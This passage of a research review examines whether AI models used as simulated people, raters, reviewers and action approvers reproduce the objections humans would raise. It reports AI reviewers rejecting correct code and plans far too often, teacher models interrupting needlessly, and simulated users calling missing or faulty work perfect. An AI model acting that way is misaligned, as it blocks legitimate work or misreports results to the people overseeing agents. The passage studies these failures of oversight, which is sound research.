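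Li and colleagues' argument assumes that a model is rewarded for matching one person. Raw language models instead learn by predicting the next word of human text, with a penalty that grows without limit as the probability they gave to the actual word approaches zero. A model does best under that rule by reporting the true proportions. The argument therefore fits the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant better than it fits the first stage. Their own evidence for it is thin. The smallest Llama model was both less accurate and less uniform than the others, as one would expect if greater accuracy reduced variety.

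Comparisons of raw models and assistants also suggest that the later training reduces variety. Jang and colleagues found that assistants were worse at drawing varied answers than their raw versions in every model family they could compare, and that the gap was larger the more training had changed the model. Further training on text without instructions didn't change the gap, so extra training in itself doesn't seem to be responsible. The choice of model may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. Grief-Albert and colleagues point out that the studies with negative results had mostly used assistants.

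Another proposed cause is stereotyping, where a model treats a few facts about people as if they determined what those people think. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on American and international surveys. Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent in the simulated answers. The Columbia twins showed a similar tendency, giving answers closer to those of personas built from 14 demographic facts than to those of the real people.

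Stereotyping could simply result from giving every member of a group that group's likeliest answer. For example, if 55 percent of one party and 45 percent of another, equally large party object to something, party explains 1 percent of the variation in answers. If a simulation gives each member the likeliest answer for their party, everyone in the first party objects and nobody in the second does. Party now explains all of the variation, and nobody disagrees with the rest of their party. Yet half of all respondents still object, so the overall standard deviation doesn't change. A simulation can therefore have a spread ratio of 1 and still lose a nurse's objection that other nurses don't share.

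The problem persists in newer models. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 47 text-generating models with a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. In a sample of 100 of the employees, 80.5 percent of the variance in answers remained after removing the differences between item means. The median for the models was about 53 percent. The researchers also scored how closely each model's answers resembled the human data overall. The newest release scored clearly below an earlier one in five of ten product lines, and clearly above in none. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came last of the 47. The overall score is a rough guide, though, because some models scored higher than a second sample of real people.

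### Describing a range of answers and acting it out

Chen and colleagues, like Jang and colleagues, found that models matched human answers better when they described a group's answers than when they acted them out. On the American survey, the mismatch with human answers was 0.011 to 0.023 when the models gave a probability for each option and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave one answer per persona, on a scale where 0 means identical.

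The choice of method can change even which answer appears most common. *Speak vs. Know* asked three models about groups in the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries. On 37 percent of the questions, the answer to which the model assigned the highest written percentage was not the one it would give if it had to pick.

Descriptions tend to be too even, which is the opposite fault from acted answers. *Speak vs. Know* measures this with entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over the options. Entropy averaged 0.77 for human answers, 0.17 to 0.51 for acted ones and 0.83 to 0.87 for described ones. Overly even descriptions can make a model look better informed than it is. Of 66 countries and regions, OLMo-3.1's descriptions matched only one better than Mongolia, though the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost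 evenly, so a vague guess fitted them well.

Giarimpampa and colleagues also found that models gave rare options too much weight when reproducing the results of a survey of 20 security practitioners. Part of this may come from the survey's small size, because an option that 3 percent of the profession would choose has a 54 percent chance of being chosen by none of 20 people. Still, a developer can't accept a model's description of a minority without checking it. If a model reports for every output that about 5 percent of reviewers would object, that doesn't help the developer find the outputs that deserve an objection.

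### Repairs from 2026

*Speak vs. Know* proposes a weighted average of the acted and described distributions. This mixture ranks the model's own most likely answer first for 95.6 percent of questions, up from 71.6 percent for descriptions alone, but its distance from the human answers rises from 28.8 to 33.8 percent. The mixture better predicts what the model will do. It doesn't help with rare objections, because if the description gives an objection 5 percent and the acted answers give it nothing, any mixture gives it less than 5 percent.

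An easier fix is to draw answers at random from a model's own probabilities. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested this on 14 models that return a probability for every point on a scale. It brought the range of answers to each question much closer to the human range. But in every model it weakened the pattern of which answers go together, and in seven of them by more than half.

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) tested the usual ways of adding variety to simulated people: more randomness, instructions to be diverse and invented life stories. All of them made the simulated people less stereotyped by making them less consistent. With one of the models, the same persona's repeated answers were only 33 to 59 percent as consistent as a human's. In the terms of *Item-Mean Surrogates*, these methods add noise where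 real people have stable reactions.

Their alternative gives each persona lasting traits, namely a level of interest in politics, priorities among six values, and particular issues on which it disagrees with its party. They then make each persona's answers more consistent and adjust the totals to match real survey results for each party. In their main test, this brought consistency to 95 percent of the human level, and correlations between answers on unrelated issues were about as strong as among people.

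The gap between the simulated public and a human sample was still larger than the gap between two human samples, and GPT-6.1 Sol improved only partly. The method is also hard to use for oversight because it draws each persona's departures from its party at random. A persona will keep an unusual view when asked again, but nothing connects that view to a fault in whatever it is reviewing. The adjustment also needs human answers to the same questions, which nobody has for a command an agent has just issued.

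## Whether AI raters reproduce disagreement among human raters

According to Premise 3, the loss of variation seen in opinion surveys also occurs in judgments of particular texts. This is only partly true for AI raters. Most models can predict to some extent which texts people will disagree about. They are worse at predicting how people will split, and they match some groups of raters better than others.

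### Disagreement that carries information

Developers have usually treated disagreement between raters as noise and settled it by majority vote. Many researchers now treat some of it as information about the text or the raters. They call it *human label variation*, a term from the computational linguist Barbara Plank.

Google researchers built a dataset called DICES to study such variation in safety ratings (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*). They took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and had 123 Americans rate the chatbot's last reply in each. They then dropped 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most datasets. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" counted as a verdict of unsafe. About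 60 percent of the verdicts were safe, 33 percent unsafe and 6 percent unsure.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Sixty-one raters called the reply unsafe and 35 called it safe. Thirty-six percent of the 25 White raters called it unsafe, compared with 70 percent of the 23 Black raters. A majority vote of three randomly chosen White raters would let the reply through about 70 percent of the time, while a vote of three Black raters would do so about 20 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the gap, in which case the raters who objected had not misread the conversation.

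But race doesn't predict a rater's verdicts well in general. Across 1,340 conversations, including the 350 in this set, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race after accounting for gender, age and education. They found larger differences when they looked at combinations of traits, such as race and gender. East Asian women were roughly half as likely as White men to rate a conversation "unsafe", while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to answer "unsafe" or "unsure".

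Some of the disagreement in DICES has other causes. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted a short list of rules to each rater's verdicts and compared it with rules fitted to safety experts' verdicts. Some raters had misunderstood the task and objected to what the user had written instead of judging the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly question about a harmful topic, and the instructions were unclear about both. There were also differences between groups. For example, college-educated raters tended to call it unsafe when the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, while raters with less education called it safe. Better training would fix the first problem and clearer instructions would settle the second, but when groups differ, someone has to decide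 whose view should count. Aroyo and colleagues admit that they can't fully separate sincere disagreement from error.

The experts also disagreed with the majority verdict of the ordinary raters in 34 percent of the conversations. In 30 percent of all conversations, the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe. A human majority vote, or an AI rater that reproduced it perfectly, would therefore approve about 105 of the 350 replies despite the experts' objections.

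### Which items divide people, and in what proportions

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures of how well a model predicts disagreement. If p is the share of raters who give an item a certain label, such as "hateful", the variance of their labels is p × (1 − p). This variance is zero when everyone agrees and highest, at 0.25, when raters split evenly.

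The first measure, *variance correlation*, is the correlation, across many items, between the variance of people's labels and the variance implied by the model's predictions. It is high if the model predicts more disagreement on the items that divide people more. The second, *distributional alignment*, is the average gap between the real p and the predicted p, so lower is better.

Suppose 70 percent of raters call a post hateful, but a model predicts that only 30 percent will. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in both cases. If the model swapped the two sides like this on every post, its variance correlation would be 1, even though its prediction for this post is off by 0.40. A developer can still use the model to choose which posts a person should check. But if the developer lets the predicted majority decide, a post that most raters object to will go through.

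A model can also estimate disagreement closely but rank items in the wrong order. Ni and colleagues give the example of two items with real shares of 0.33 and 0.40, for which a model predicts 0.40 and 0.33. Each prediction is off by only 0.07, but the model is wrong about which item is more divisive.

Neither measure is good at detecting the loss of a rare objection. If 5 percent of people would object to each item and a model predicts that nobody will, the average gap is 0.05, which is smaller than any model in the experiments achieved. A panel of five human raters will usually miss such an objection too. Most evidence about AI raters therefore concerns much more common objections.

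### Which reasoning and training help

Ni and colleagues tested models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on three tasks: detecting hate speech, labelling emotions and choosing the more helpful of two chatbot answers. They compared reasoning models to ordinary assistants trained with RLHF. Developers train reasoning models to work through problems at length, using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

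On items where people were strongly divided, the reasoning models predicted the split better than the ordinary assistants in only 18 percent of comparisons. On randomly chosen items the results were mixed. Asking the ordinary assistants to think step by step improved their predictions on divisive items in 70 percent of comparisons, so reasoning is not harmful in itself. Making the reasoning models think for longer rarely helped.

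The researchers read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and an ordinary one gave different predictions. In 85 percent of them, the reasoning model assumed that all raters would apply the written guidelines the same way, while the ordinary one considered their different backgrounds. That assumption may suit an approver that applies a fixed list of rules, but it makes people's ratings harder to predict. All the reasoning models came from DeepSeek's early-2025 R1 series, so newer ones may do better.

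Even the ordinary assistants did poorly on the divisive items. The researchers had picked items on which the smaller side made up at least a third of the raters, so a model that always answered "50 percent" would have been off by 17 points at most. Averaged over model sizes, the assistants' predictions were off by 19 to 29 points, depending on the task and method. The models had no information indicating that all the items were divisive, but errors this large can easily make a narrow majority look like a minority.

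Larger models generally predicted better, though size helped more with the majority label than with disagreement. Showing the models a few labelled examples improved their predictions for hate speech but worsened them for chatbot answers. Training on thousands of human labels worked more reliably, and two much smaller models trained this way beat the best large model on eight of ten test sets.

Reinforcement learning can also improve these predictions if the reward reflects human disagreement. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) had a model give a label, an explanation and a confidence level. The reward was higher the closer this confidence was to the share of people who had chosen that label. On sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness, the model's confidence came to reflect human disagreement better, and its labels remained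 as accurate. This suggests that the reasoning models had trouble because they were rewarded for a single right answer. However, the method needs several human labels for each training item, and these datasets had only three to six.

### What AI annotators miss

In *Under the Surface*, Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) compared many kinds of model-generated data with human data. They found that models often missed minority perspectives when producing labels and preferences. They described their study as preliminary, and the models they tested are now old.

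In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four large language models to label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times each. The models' answers varied somewhat more on comments that people disagreed about, but the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.24. A small model trained on human labels reached 0.47. Using human labels to correct the large models' answers afterwards narrowed the gap between their answers and people's by at most 14 percent.

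The large models did best on emotions that people express in obvious words, such as gratitude and love, and worst on those that depend on context, such as approval. Models may have the same weakness when they rate safety. The chatbot's reply about the lynching tree contains no offensive word, so a rater that relies on wording could easily rate it safe.

AI raters also disagree with one another about safety. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label chatbot answers about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Any two models disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the answers, even when both came from the same company, so replacing one AI rater with another could change that share of the labels. The five were versions of GPT-4o and small Qwen models, all old by late 2026. Earlier studies found even more disagreement among people.

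One way to recover a missing objection is to tell the model whose view to take. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this with 23 models, which judged how polite, intimate or offensive texts were. Without this instruction, the models tended to match White and college-educated raters best. Telling an assistant to judge as a member of a group brought its ratings closer to the real ratings of majority groups but moved them further from those of minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness. The raw models underlying the assistants did not show this pattern.

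One of their examples is a Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies. Of four women who rated it, two chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle of the scale and one chose "very offensive". Without instructions to judge as a woman, a Llama model gave the top two levels of offensiveness a combined probability of 53 percent. With them, that fell to about 1 percent, and the model gave "not offensive at all" 84 percent. Four raters are too few to establish what women in general think of the comment, but the instruction nearly eliminated an objection that one of them had made.

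Adding demographic information did help in a test with generated images. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports that it raised the correlation between a small Google model's safety ratings and those of a diverse group of people from 0.024 to 0.23, though the improvement was inconsistent and the match was still poor.

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on content moderation, using posts that people had rated for hate, violence and similar problems. The models were less certain about posts that divided the human raters. But when models gave a label that no human rater had chosen, those with 7 or 8 billion parameters were more confident than those with 1 or 1.5 billion. If the pattern continues in larger models, a platform that sends only uncertain verdicts to human reviewers would miss some of the worst mismatches between model and human labels.

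Lai and colleagues also report that the models were least similar to young men from sub-Saharan Africa, the largest group of raters in the dataset they used for this comparison. The effect was small. About 22 percent of these men were among the quarter of raters most similar to the models, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

### Texts that divide both people and models

The best evidence against premise 3 is *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026). The three researchers, all PhD students trained in political science, labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. Thirteen models followed the same written rules, and 165 crowd workers labelled a selection of the texts. The questions were yes-or-no, such as whether a passage was about taxes.

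To see where models and people disagreed, the researchers set one human coder aside and checked whether the other two agreed. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the models matched the coder who was set aside about 89 percent of the time when the other two agreed and 66 percent when they disagreed.

The second figure is more favourable to the models than it looks. When two coders split on a yes-or-no question, the third must side with one of them and so belongs to the majority. Models that matched the third coder 66 percent of the time therefore sided with the lone dissenter 34 percent of the time, close to the dissenter's one-third share of the panel. If the models had always given the majority answer, the dissenter's view would have disappeared.

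The models also disagreed with one another more often on texts that divided people. In the same seven tasks, two randomly drawn models gave different labels about 7.5 percent of the time when the three people agreed and 25 percent of the time when they didn't. Vague rules caused some of this disagreement. When the researchers rewrote the rules for one task, agreement among the people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most of the recent models came closer to the human labels.

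These results don't necessarily contradict the weak correlations that Inoshita and colleagues found. Disagreement can be much higher on average for divisive texts than for other texts, even if it is hard to predict for any single text. Nakamura and colleagues also compared different models, while Inoshita and colleagues asked the same model repeatedly. The tasks matter too, because deciding whether a passage is about taxes depends less on personal experience than deciding whether a reply is threatening. Three political scientists are also unlikely to differ the way Black and White raters did over the lynching tree.

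Agreement with people can be the wrong goal. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing one human label per item with a model's label and checking whether the panel still agrees about as well as before. With the best prompt for each model, models passed in 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and many of them increased agreement. But a model that always gives the most common answer would also increase agreement, because it never dissents. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters, and recommend running the test within each group when those differences matter.

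### Disagreement between models as a warning

If models tend to disagree about the same texts as people do, a developer could have several models rate each item and send the disputed items to a person. Nakamura and colleagues recommend this for research, though they call disagreement between models an imperfect signal.

Their figures give a rough idea of how imperfectly disagreement between models signals disagreement between people. The three people split on about a fifth of the texts in the seven better tasks. Suppose two randomly drawn models label 1,000 such texts. They would disagree on about 50 of the 200 texts that divide people and on about 60 of the other 800. A person who checked those 110 texts would find 50 disputed ones, compared with about 22 in a random selection of the same size. But the models would agree on the other 150 disputed texts, so those would not be flagged. Adding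 more models would catch more of them but would also produce more false warnings.

A warning of this kind also doesn't show who objects or why. For the lynching tree conversation, it would show that the verdict is uncertain, but not that most Black raters object and most White raters don't. If the developer then sends the conversation to one randomly chosen White rater, that person will probably not call it unsafe. The rules that Oesterling and colleagues fitted can show which groups object and to what, but fitting them requires many human labels from each group.

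There will also be no warning if all the models overlook the same problem. This could plausibly happen with objections from minority groups, since the models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested tended to resemble the same majority groups. Models from five different companies could all approve a reply that most of the people it concerns would reject, and their agreement would make the approval look reliable.

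## How readily simulated people refuse, complain or step in

The experiments don't show that models are generally reluctant to object. Models that play customers mostly refuse and complain less than real customers do, but models that watch a student or check finished work often object too much. If models were reluctant to object in every role, they might lose rare objections for that reason, and evidence from simulated customers would also be evidence about simulated overseers. Nearly all of these experiments measure common objections, which people make in perhaps a tenth or a quarter of cases, so they are only indirect evidence about rare ones.

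### Customers who never lose interest

Researchers usually compare simulated customers with paid participants who have a set task, such as booking a flight. These participants can't decide that they no longer want the flight. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, instead used real customers, drawing on 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service on behalf of their adult children. The parent eventually paid in 793 of the conversations.

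Chen stopped 374 of these conversations, about half with buyers, at several points. At each point, a Claude model wrote the parent's next message using the conversation so far and some facts about the parent. An AI model then sorted the real and simulated messages into stages, from resisting the sale to deciding to pay.

Among parents who never paid, 25.1 percent of the real messages expressed resistance, but only 13.5 percent of the simulated ones did. The simulated parents weighed up the purchase more often, in 40.1 percent of messages compared with 21.9 percent of the real ones. Where one real parent had written "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. The share of messages showing a decision to buy was 4.3 percent in both sets. For parents who did pay, the gap in resistance was much smaller, with 13.6 percent of simulated messages expressing it compared with 16.0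 percent of real ones. A DeepSeek model playing the parents produced almost the same pattern.

The error also depended on what the sales agent had just done. After a sales pitch, 45 percent of real parents and 75 percent of simulated ones weighed up the purchase. After a neutral question, 3.5 percent of real parents and 4.7 percent of simulated ones did. A company that tested its agent on these simulated parents would greatly overestimate how well pitching works.

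Chen then told the model that it could be uninterested, curt or impatient. The simulated parents went from 0.24 points too keen on average to 0.04 points too reluctant, on a scale from 0 for resisting to 4 for deciding to pay. But simulations of parents who never paid were still 0.10 too keen, while simulations of parents who did pay had become 0.19 too reluctant. The model now refused about as often as real parents did, but too many of its refusals came when it was simulating parents who had actually paid.

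Chen concludes that the model lacks a way of behaving rather than information, because it is given the same conversation as the parent. This is doubtful, since the parent also knows things that aren't in the conversation, such as whether they can afford the service. Suppose that after some exchange, half the parents will buy and ask about the price, while the other half won't buy and say they are busy. A perfect simulator given only the exchange would ask about the price half the time. It would look too reluctant compared with the buyers and too keen compared with the others, which is the pattern Chen's instruction produced. The original result, in which simulated parents were too keen on average, is better evidence of a reluctance to refuse.

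An AI approver has the same difficulty guessing whether a user would agree to something, because the user's wishes may not appear in anything it can read.

The study covers one service in one country, and Chen notes that the parents' indirect refusals are partly cultural. An AI model labelled all the messages, but the gap between buyers and non-buyers was at least as large when a DeepSeek model labelled them instead.

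### Putting up with an agent's mistakes

Complaining about a mistake is closer to oversight than declining to buy something. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, with an agent running on GPT-5.2. In one task the agent opened the wrong flight reservation, and the human customer bluntly repeated that it was the wrong one. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised for not knowing the right reservation number. It then told the agent to go ahead and add three bags to a trip the agent had just said was a different one.

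People also used more accusing language in general, while GPT-4o more often politely suggested an alternative, such as trying an email address instead (19.1 percent of its messages, compared with 8.4 percent of people's). However, the researchers counted words and phrases across all messages without checking which messages followed an error, so these figures don't show how often a simulated customer let a mistake pass. The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with human customers and up to 77.8 percent with simulated ones, and its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators than with people.

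After each conversation, the participants rated the agent, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. Its scores for how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by 55 percent of the scale, and its overall scores were higher by 18 percent of the scale. GPT-5.1 was more lenient than people about the experience of talking to the agent, which it hadn't had, but slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task, which it could check against the conversation.

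As in Chen's study, instructions didn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to push back and to show frustration after errors. Over 50 tasks, emotional language became rarer, and the model's overall resemblance to human customers fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. This was a small experiment with a single prompt.

Simulated customers make some tasks easier for an agent than real people do, and others harder. In *Lost in Simulation* (January 2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues gave 18 shopping tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers used polite phrases in 39.2 percent of their messages, compared with 19.9 percent for people. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60 percent of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0 percent of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers,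 it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with Americans. Part of the latter difference is probably chance, because the researchers grouped the tasks by the results of only five simulated runs each.

The mismatch also varied by dialect. Success rates with simulated customers differed from those with real customers by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also completed fewer of the second group's tasks, 39.4 percent against 50.6 percent. A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers could therefore miss complaints from the customers the agent serves worst.

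Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones to see who was responsible. They blamed the agent alone in 48.9 percent of the simulated conversations and 24.5 percent of the real ones. Real customers more often misunderstood something or left out part of the task, so simulated customers give an agent less practice in handling those mistakes.

Newer simulators can still approve faulty work. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes replays, with simulated users, of real sessions in which people had asked agents to make things such as apps and images. One person wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered both images, while another delivered only text prompts for generating them elsewhere, and the simulated user called both results perfect. Another person had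 repeatedly asked for an image in 8K resolution, but the simulated user accepted one with a sixteenth of the pixels.

The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is. But they also found that a developer might not notice the problem. When they told some simulated users to approve broken work, those users got better combined scores on three existing sets of tests for simulators than ordinary simulated users did.

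### Arguing with a chatbot

Other simulated users object more than real ones. For *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) collected about 1,800 real conversations in which a chatbot had clearly disputed or endorsed something the user had said. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna read each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5 percent of the time when the chatbot had disputed their view and 8.2 percent when it had endorsed their view. GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1 percent of the time in both cases.

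However, Huang found very different results depending on whether another AI model judged the chatbot's position to be correct, so the simulated user wasn't objecting at random.

| Who replied, and to what | Pushback when the chatbot was right | Pushback when the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real users, after a dispute | 19.3% | 23.8% |
| Real users, after an endorsement | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna, after a dispute | 21.1% | 48.8% |
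| GPT-6 Luna, after an endorsement | 16.2% | 58.1% |

Real users mostly reacted to being contradicted, while GPT-6 Luna mostly reacted to errors, even errors in the view it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, the user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but GPT-6 Luna, playing the same user, explained what was wrong with it.

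GPT-6 Luna therefore imitates the user poorly, which is a failure if a developer wants to know how real users will react. But it may be better than the real user at catching the chatbot's mistakes, since its objections depended much more on whether the chatbot was right.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The model that judged correctness, GPT-6.1 Sol, belongs to the same family as GPT-6 Luna, so the two may share mistaken beliefs. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged 150 of the disputes instead, GPT-6 Luna still pushed back twice as often when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, but so did real users. GPT-6.1 Sol also decided what counted as pushback, and in a separate test it recognised less than half of people's disagreements.

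Other models behaved differently in the same role. Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back after 50 percent of disputes, more than twice the human rate, and Claude Haiku 4.5 after 13.5 percent, below the human rate. A developer therefore can't tell whether a simulated user will be too agreeable or too argumentative without testing the particular model.

### Teachers who interrupt and reviewers who reject

Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, gave models a role much closer to supervision. A small Qwen model acted as a student and wrote out its reasoning as it solved problems. A teacher, either a person or one of four larger models, read this reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher could wait or interrupt with a message, but only once per problem. On 30 brain teasers, the models interrupted 94 percent of the time and people 74 percent. On average, the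 models interrupted about a quarter of the way through the reasoning, and people about three quarters of the way through.

Many of these interruptions were justified, because the student got 24 of the 30 brain teasers wrong when left alone. On the six it solved, the models interrupted 72 percent of the time and people 37 percent. If all 30 problems count equally, the models must have interrupted on nearly all of the 24 failures, and people on about 83 percent of them. The models therefore caught more of the failures than people did, but interrupted needlessly about twice as often on the problems the student could solve.

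Two of the models interrupted about as often whether the student was going to succeed or fail. Across 1,500 problems in mathematics, programming and brain teasers, GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98 percent of those the student would have solved alone, and GPT-OSS-120B on 100 percent. About a quarter of all four models' interruptions corrected a wrong answer, but 5 percent turned a right answer into a wrong one.

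AI reviewers of finished work can also object too readily. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested them on code that describes computer chips and found that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct code. Asking reviewers for their reasoning before their verdict helped more than any other change. The study also found that tests with artificial bugs understated how often reviewers missed real ones.

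Some checkers err more often by being too lenient than by being too strict. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of answers to mathematics and reasoning problems. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 60 to 65 percent of errors for the three best judges.

Some objections that look like false alarms are correct, because the reviewer has found an error the researchers weren't looking for. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), AI judges flagged answers that had avoided a false claim the researchers were trying to induce. When people checked 25 of these answers, they found a different, real error in 22. Two others had the wrong label and one was unclear, so none was definitely a false alarm.

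### Role, instructions, training or missing information

Huang's results show that the role alone doesn't determine how often a model objects, since one Claude model pushed back nearly four times as often as another in the same role. The role might still contribute to these differences, because a customer is supposed to want something and a reviewer is supposed to find faults. GPT-5.1 was generous when it rated a customer's experience, while the closely related GPT-5.2 interrupted almost every student, but nobody has put one model in both roles with the same material.

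Explicit instructions to look for faults don't fully explain the strictness either, because Teo and colleagues found broadly similar behaviour when they told the teachers to interrupt only if truly necessary.

Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, tested how the length of a review affects the verdict. Six AI reviewers read between one and eight actions that an agent planned to take, and were told not to reject a plan merely because they were unsure about it. The plans came in pairs that were identical except that one ended with a wrong action. On shopping tasks, lengthening the review from two actions to eight raised the share of faulty plans that Llama 3.3 rejected from 80 to 97 percent, but it also raised the share of correct plans it rejected from 19 to 94 percent. The other five reviewers rejected every correct plan of eight actions, despite the instruction.

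The likely cause was missing information. An agent normally sees the result of looking up an order before it changes the order. In a long review neither action has happened yet, so the reviewer has to judge the change without that result. Han and colleagues tested this by supplying the missing results for plans of eight actions. The gap between Llama's rejection rates for faulty and correct plans grew from 3.5 to 49 percentage points.

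Two other experiments support this explanation. Teo and colleagues let the teachers read the student's complete reasoning and see whether the answer was right before deciding. Across all the problems, the models then interrupted less than 3 percent of the time when the student had succeeded. People hardly changed their behavior and still stepped in on 40 percent of the brain teasers the student had solved. Some wanted to praise the student, and others to point out a bad step on the way to a right answer. The models seem to have interrupted mainly because they expected failure, while people had other reasons as well.

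In *Beyond Accuracy*, the AI overseers gave reasons for 934 false alarms. Some overseers read excerpts that weren't labelled with the option each described, and they cited this problem in about 60 percent of their 592 false alarms. When the excerpts were labelled, this reason disappeared and false alarms fell to 342. In about half of those, the overseer treated a requirement that nobody had confirmed as one that the work had failed.

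Chen attributes the agreeable customers to helpfulness training. Developers train assistants to be responsive and to move a conversation forward, and the training data probably contains few people who say they are busy and then stop replying. This could also explain the intrusive teachers, since interrupting a student is a way of helping, while waiting, like a customer leaving, adds nothing to the conversation. But helpfulness doesn't obviously explain why GPT-6 Luna corrected its own user's argument or why code reviewers rejected correct code. None of these studies compared assistants with the raw models they came from, which would be the most direct test.

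Another possibility is that models object readily when there is something to check, and rarely when the objection depends on what a person wants. A claim about black holes can be false and a program can contain a bug, but a parent who says "no need" to a matchmaker isn't correcting an error. This would also fit how GPT-5.1 rated the experience generously and the result slightly strictly. It doesn't fit the simulated user who called a missing logo perfect, and nobody has tested it directly. If this is right, an AI approver would be better at noticing that a command deletes the wrong folder than that the user would never have agreed to the deletion.

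### The right number of objections in the wrong places

Comparing how often people and models object can't show whether the models object to the right things. For instance, Chen's instruction roughly corrected how often the simulated parents refused, but their refusals were still badly distributed.

A reviewer that objects more often can also improve accuracy less. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model answered questions, a reviewer accepted or rejected each answer, and the model could revise rejected answers. When the model reviewed its own answers, it caught more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35 percent of the correct answers, and its accuracy didn't improve significantly. A reviewer from a different model family caught fewer errors but was the only one that significantly improved accuracy. It made 2.3 rejections for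 each useful correction, compared with 6.6 for self-review.

Self-review did little damage, but only because the model usually didn't act on it. The model wrongly rejected 18 correct answers and changed three of them, all to wrong answers. If it had acted on every mistaken rejection, it would have done worse than with no review.

A study of robots shows that timing matters too. Researchers who train robots with human corrections often test their methods on simulated people first. These simulated people are usually simple rules, not language models. A common rule is that the person takes over when the robot makes a bad move. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked this rule against eight real people who supervised a simulated robot arm in 24 training runs.

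The researchers estimated how good the robot's position was at each moment, a quantity they call its value, V. The robot's moves just before people took over were hardly worse than its other moves. What distinguished these moments was that V had stopped rising or had begun to fall. The researchers therefore wrote a new rule, in which the simulated person is likely to step in at time t if

V(t) − V(t − k) < δ,

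where k is the number of steps the person looks back and δ is the least progress they will tolerate.

They then used several simulated people to rank six training methods and compared the rankings with one based on real people. The new rule produced the same order as the real people. A simulated person who stepped in at random, but as often as real people did, matched the real ranking less well, so matching the frequency alone wasn't enough. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because there were only six methods and the researchers had tuned k and δ on human data.

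The study is also relevant to premise 4, that human overseers would have made the missing objections. If people who supervise software agents also wait for progress to stall before stepping in, they may fail to stop a single disastrous command from an agent that is otherwise doing well. But the study is weak evidence for this, because it had only eight participants, and they were helping a robot arm to learn rather than guarding against harm.

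## AI reviewers that approve or block an agent's actions

The best place to test premises 3 and 4 is where an AI model has already replaced human approvers, because both can judge the same commands. People approve most plainly dangerous commands and AI approvers stop most of them, which is evidence against both premises. AI approvers do much worse when the danger depends on what the user wanted or on facts that the command doesn't reveal. Researchers also know least about how people would do in those cases.

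### Learning to imitate a person's blocks

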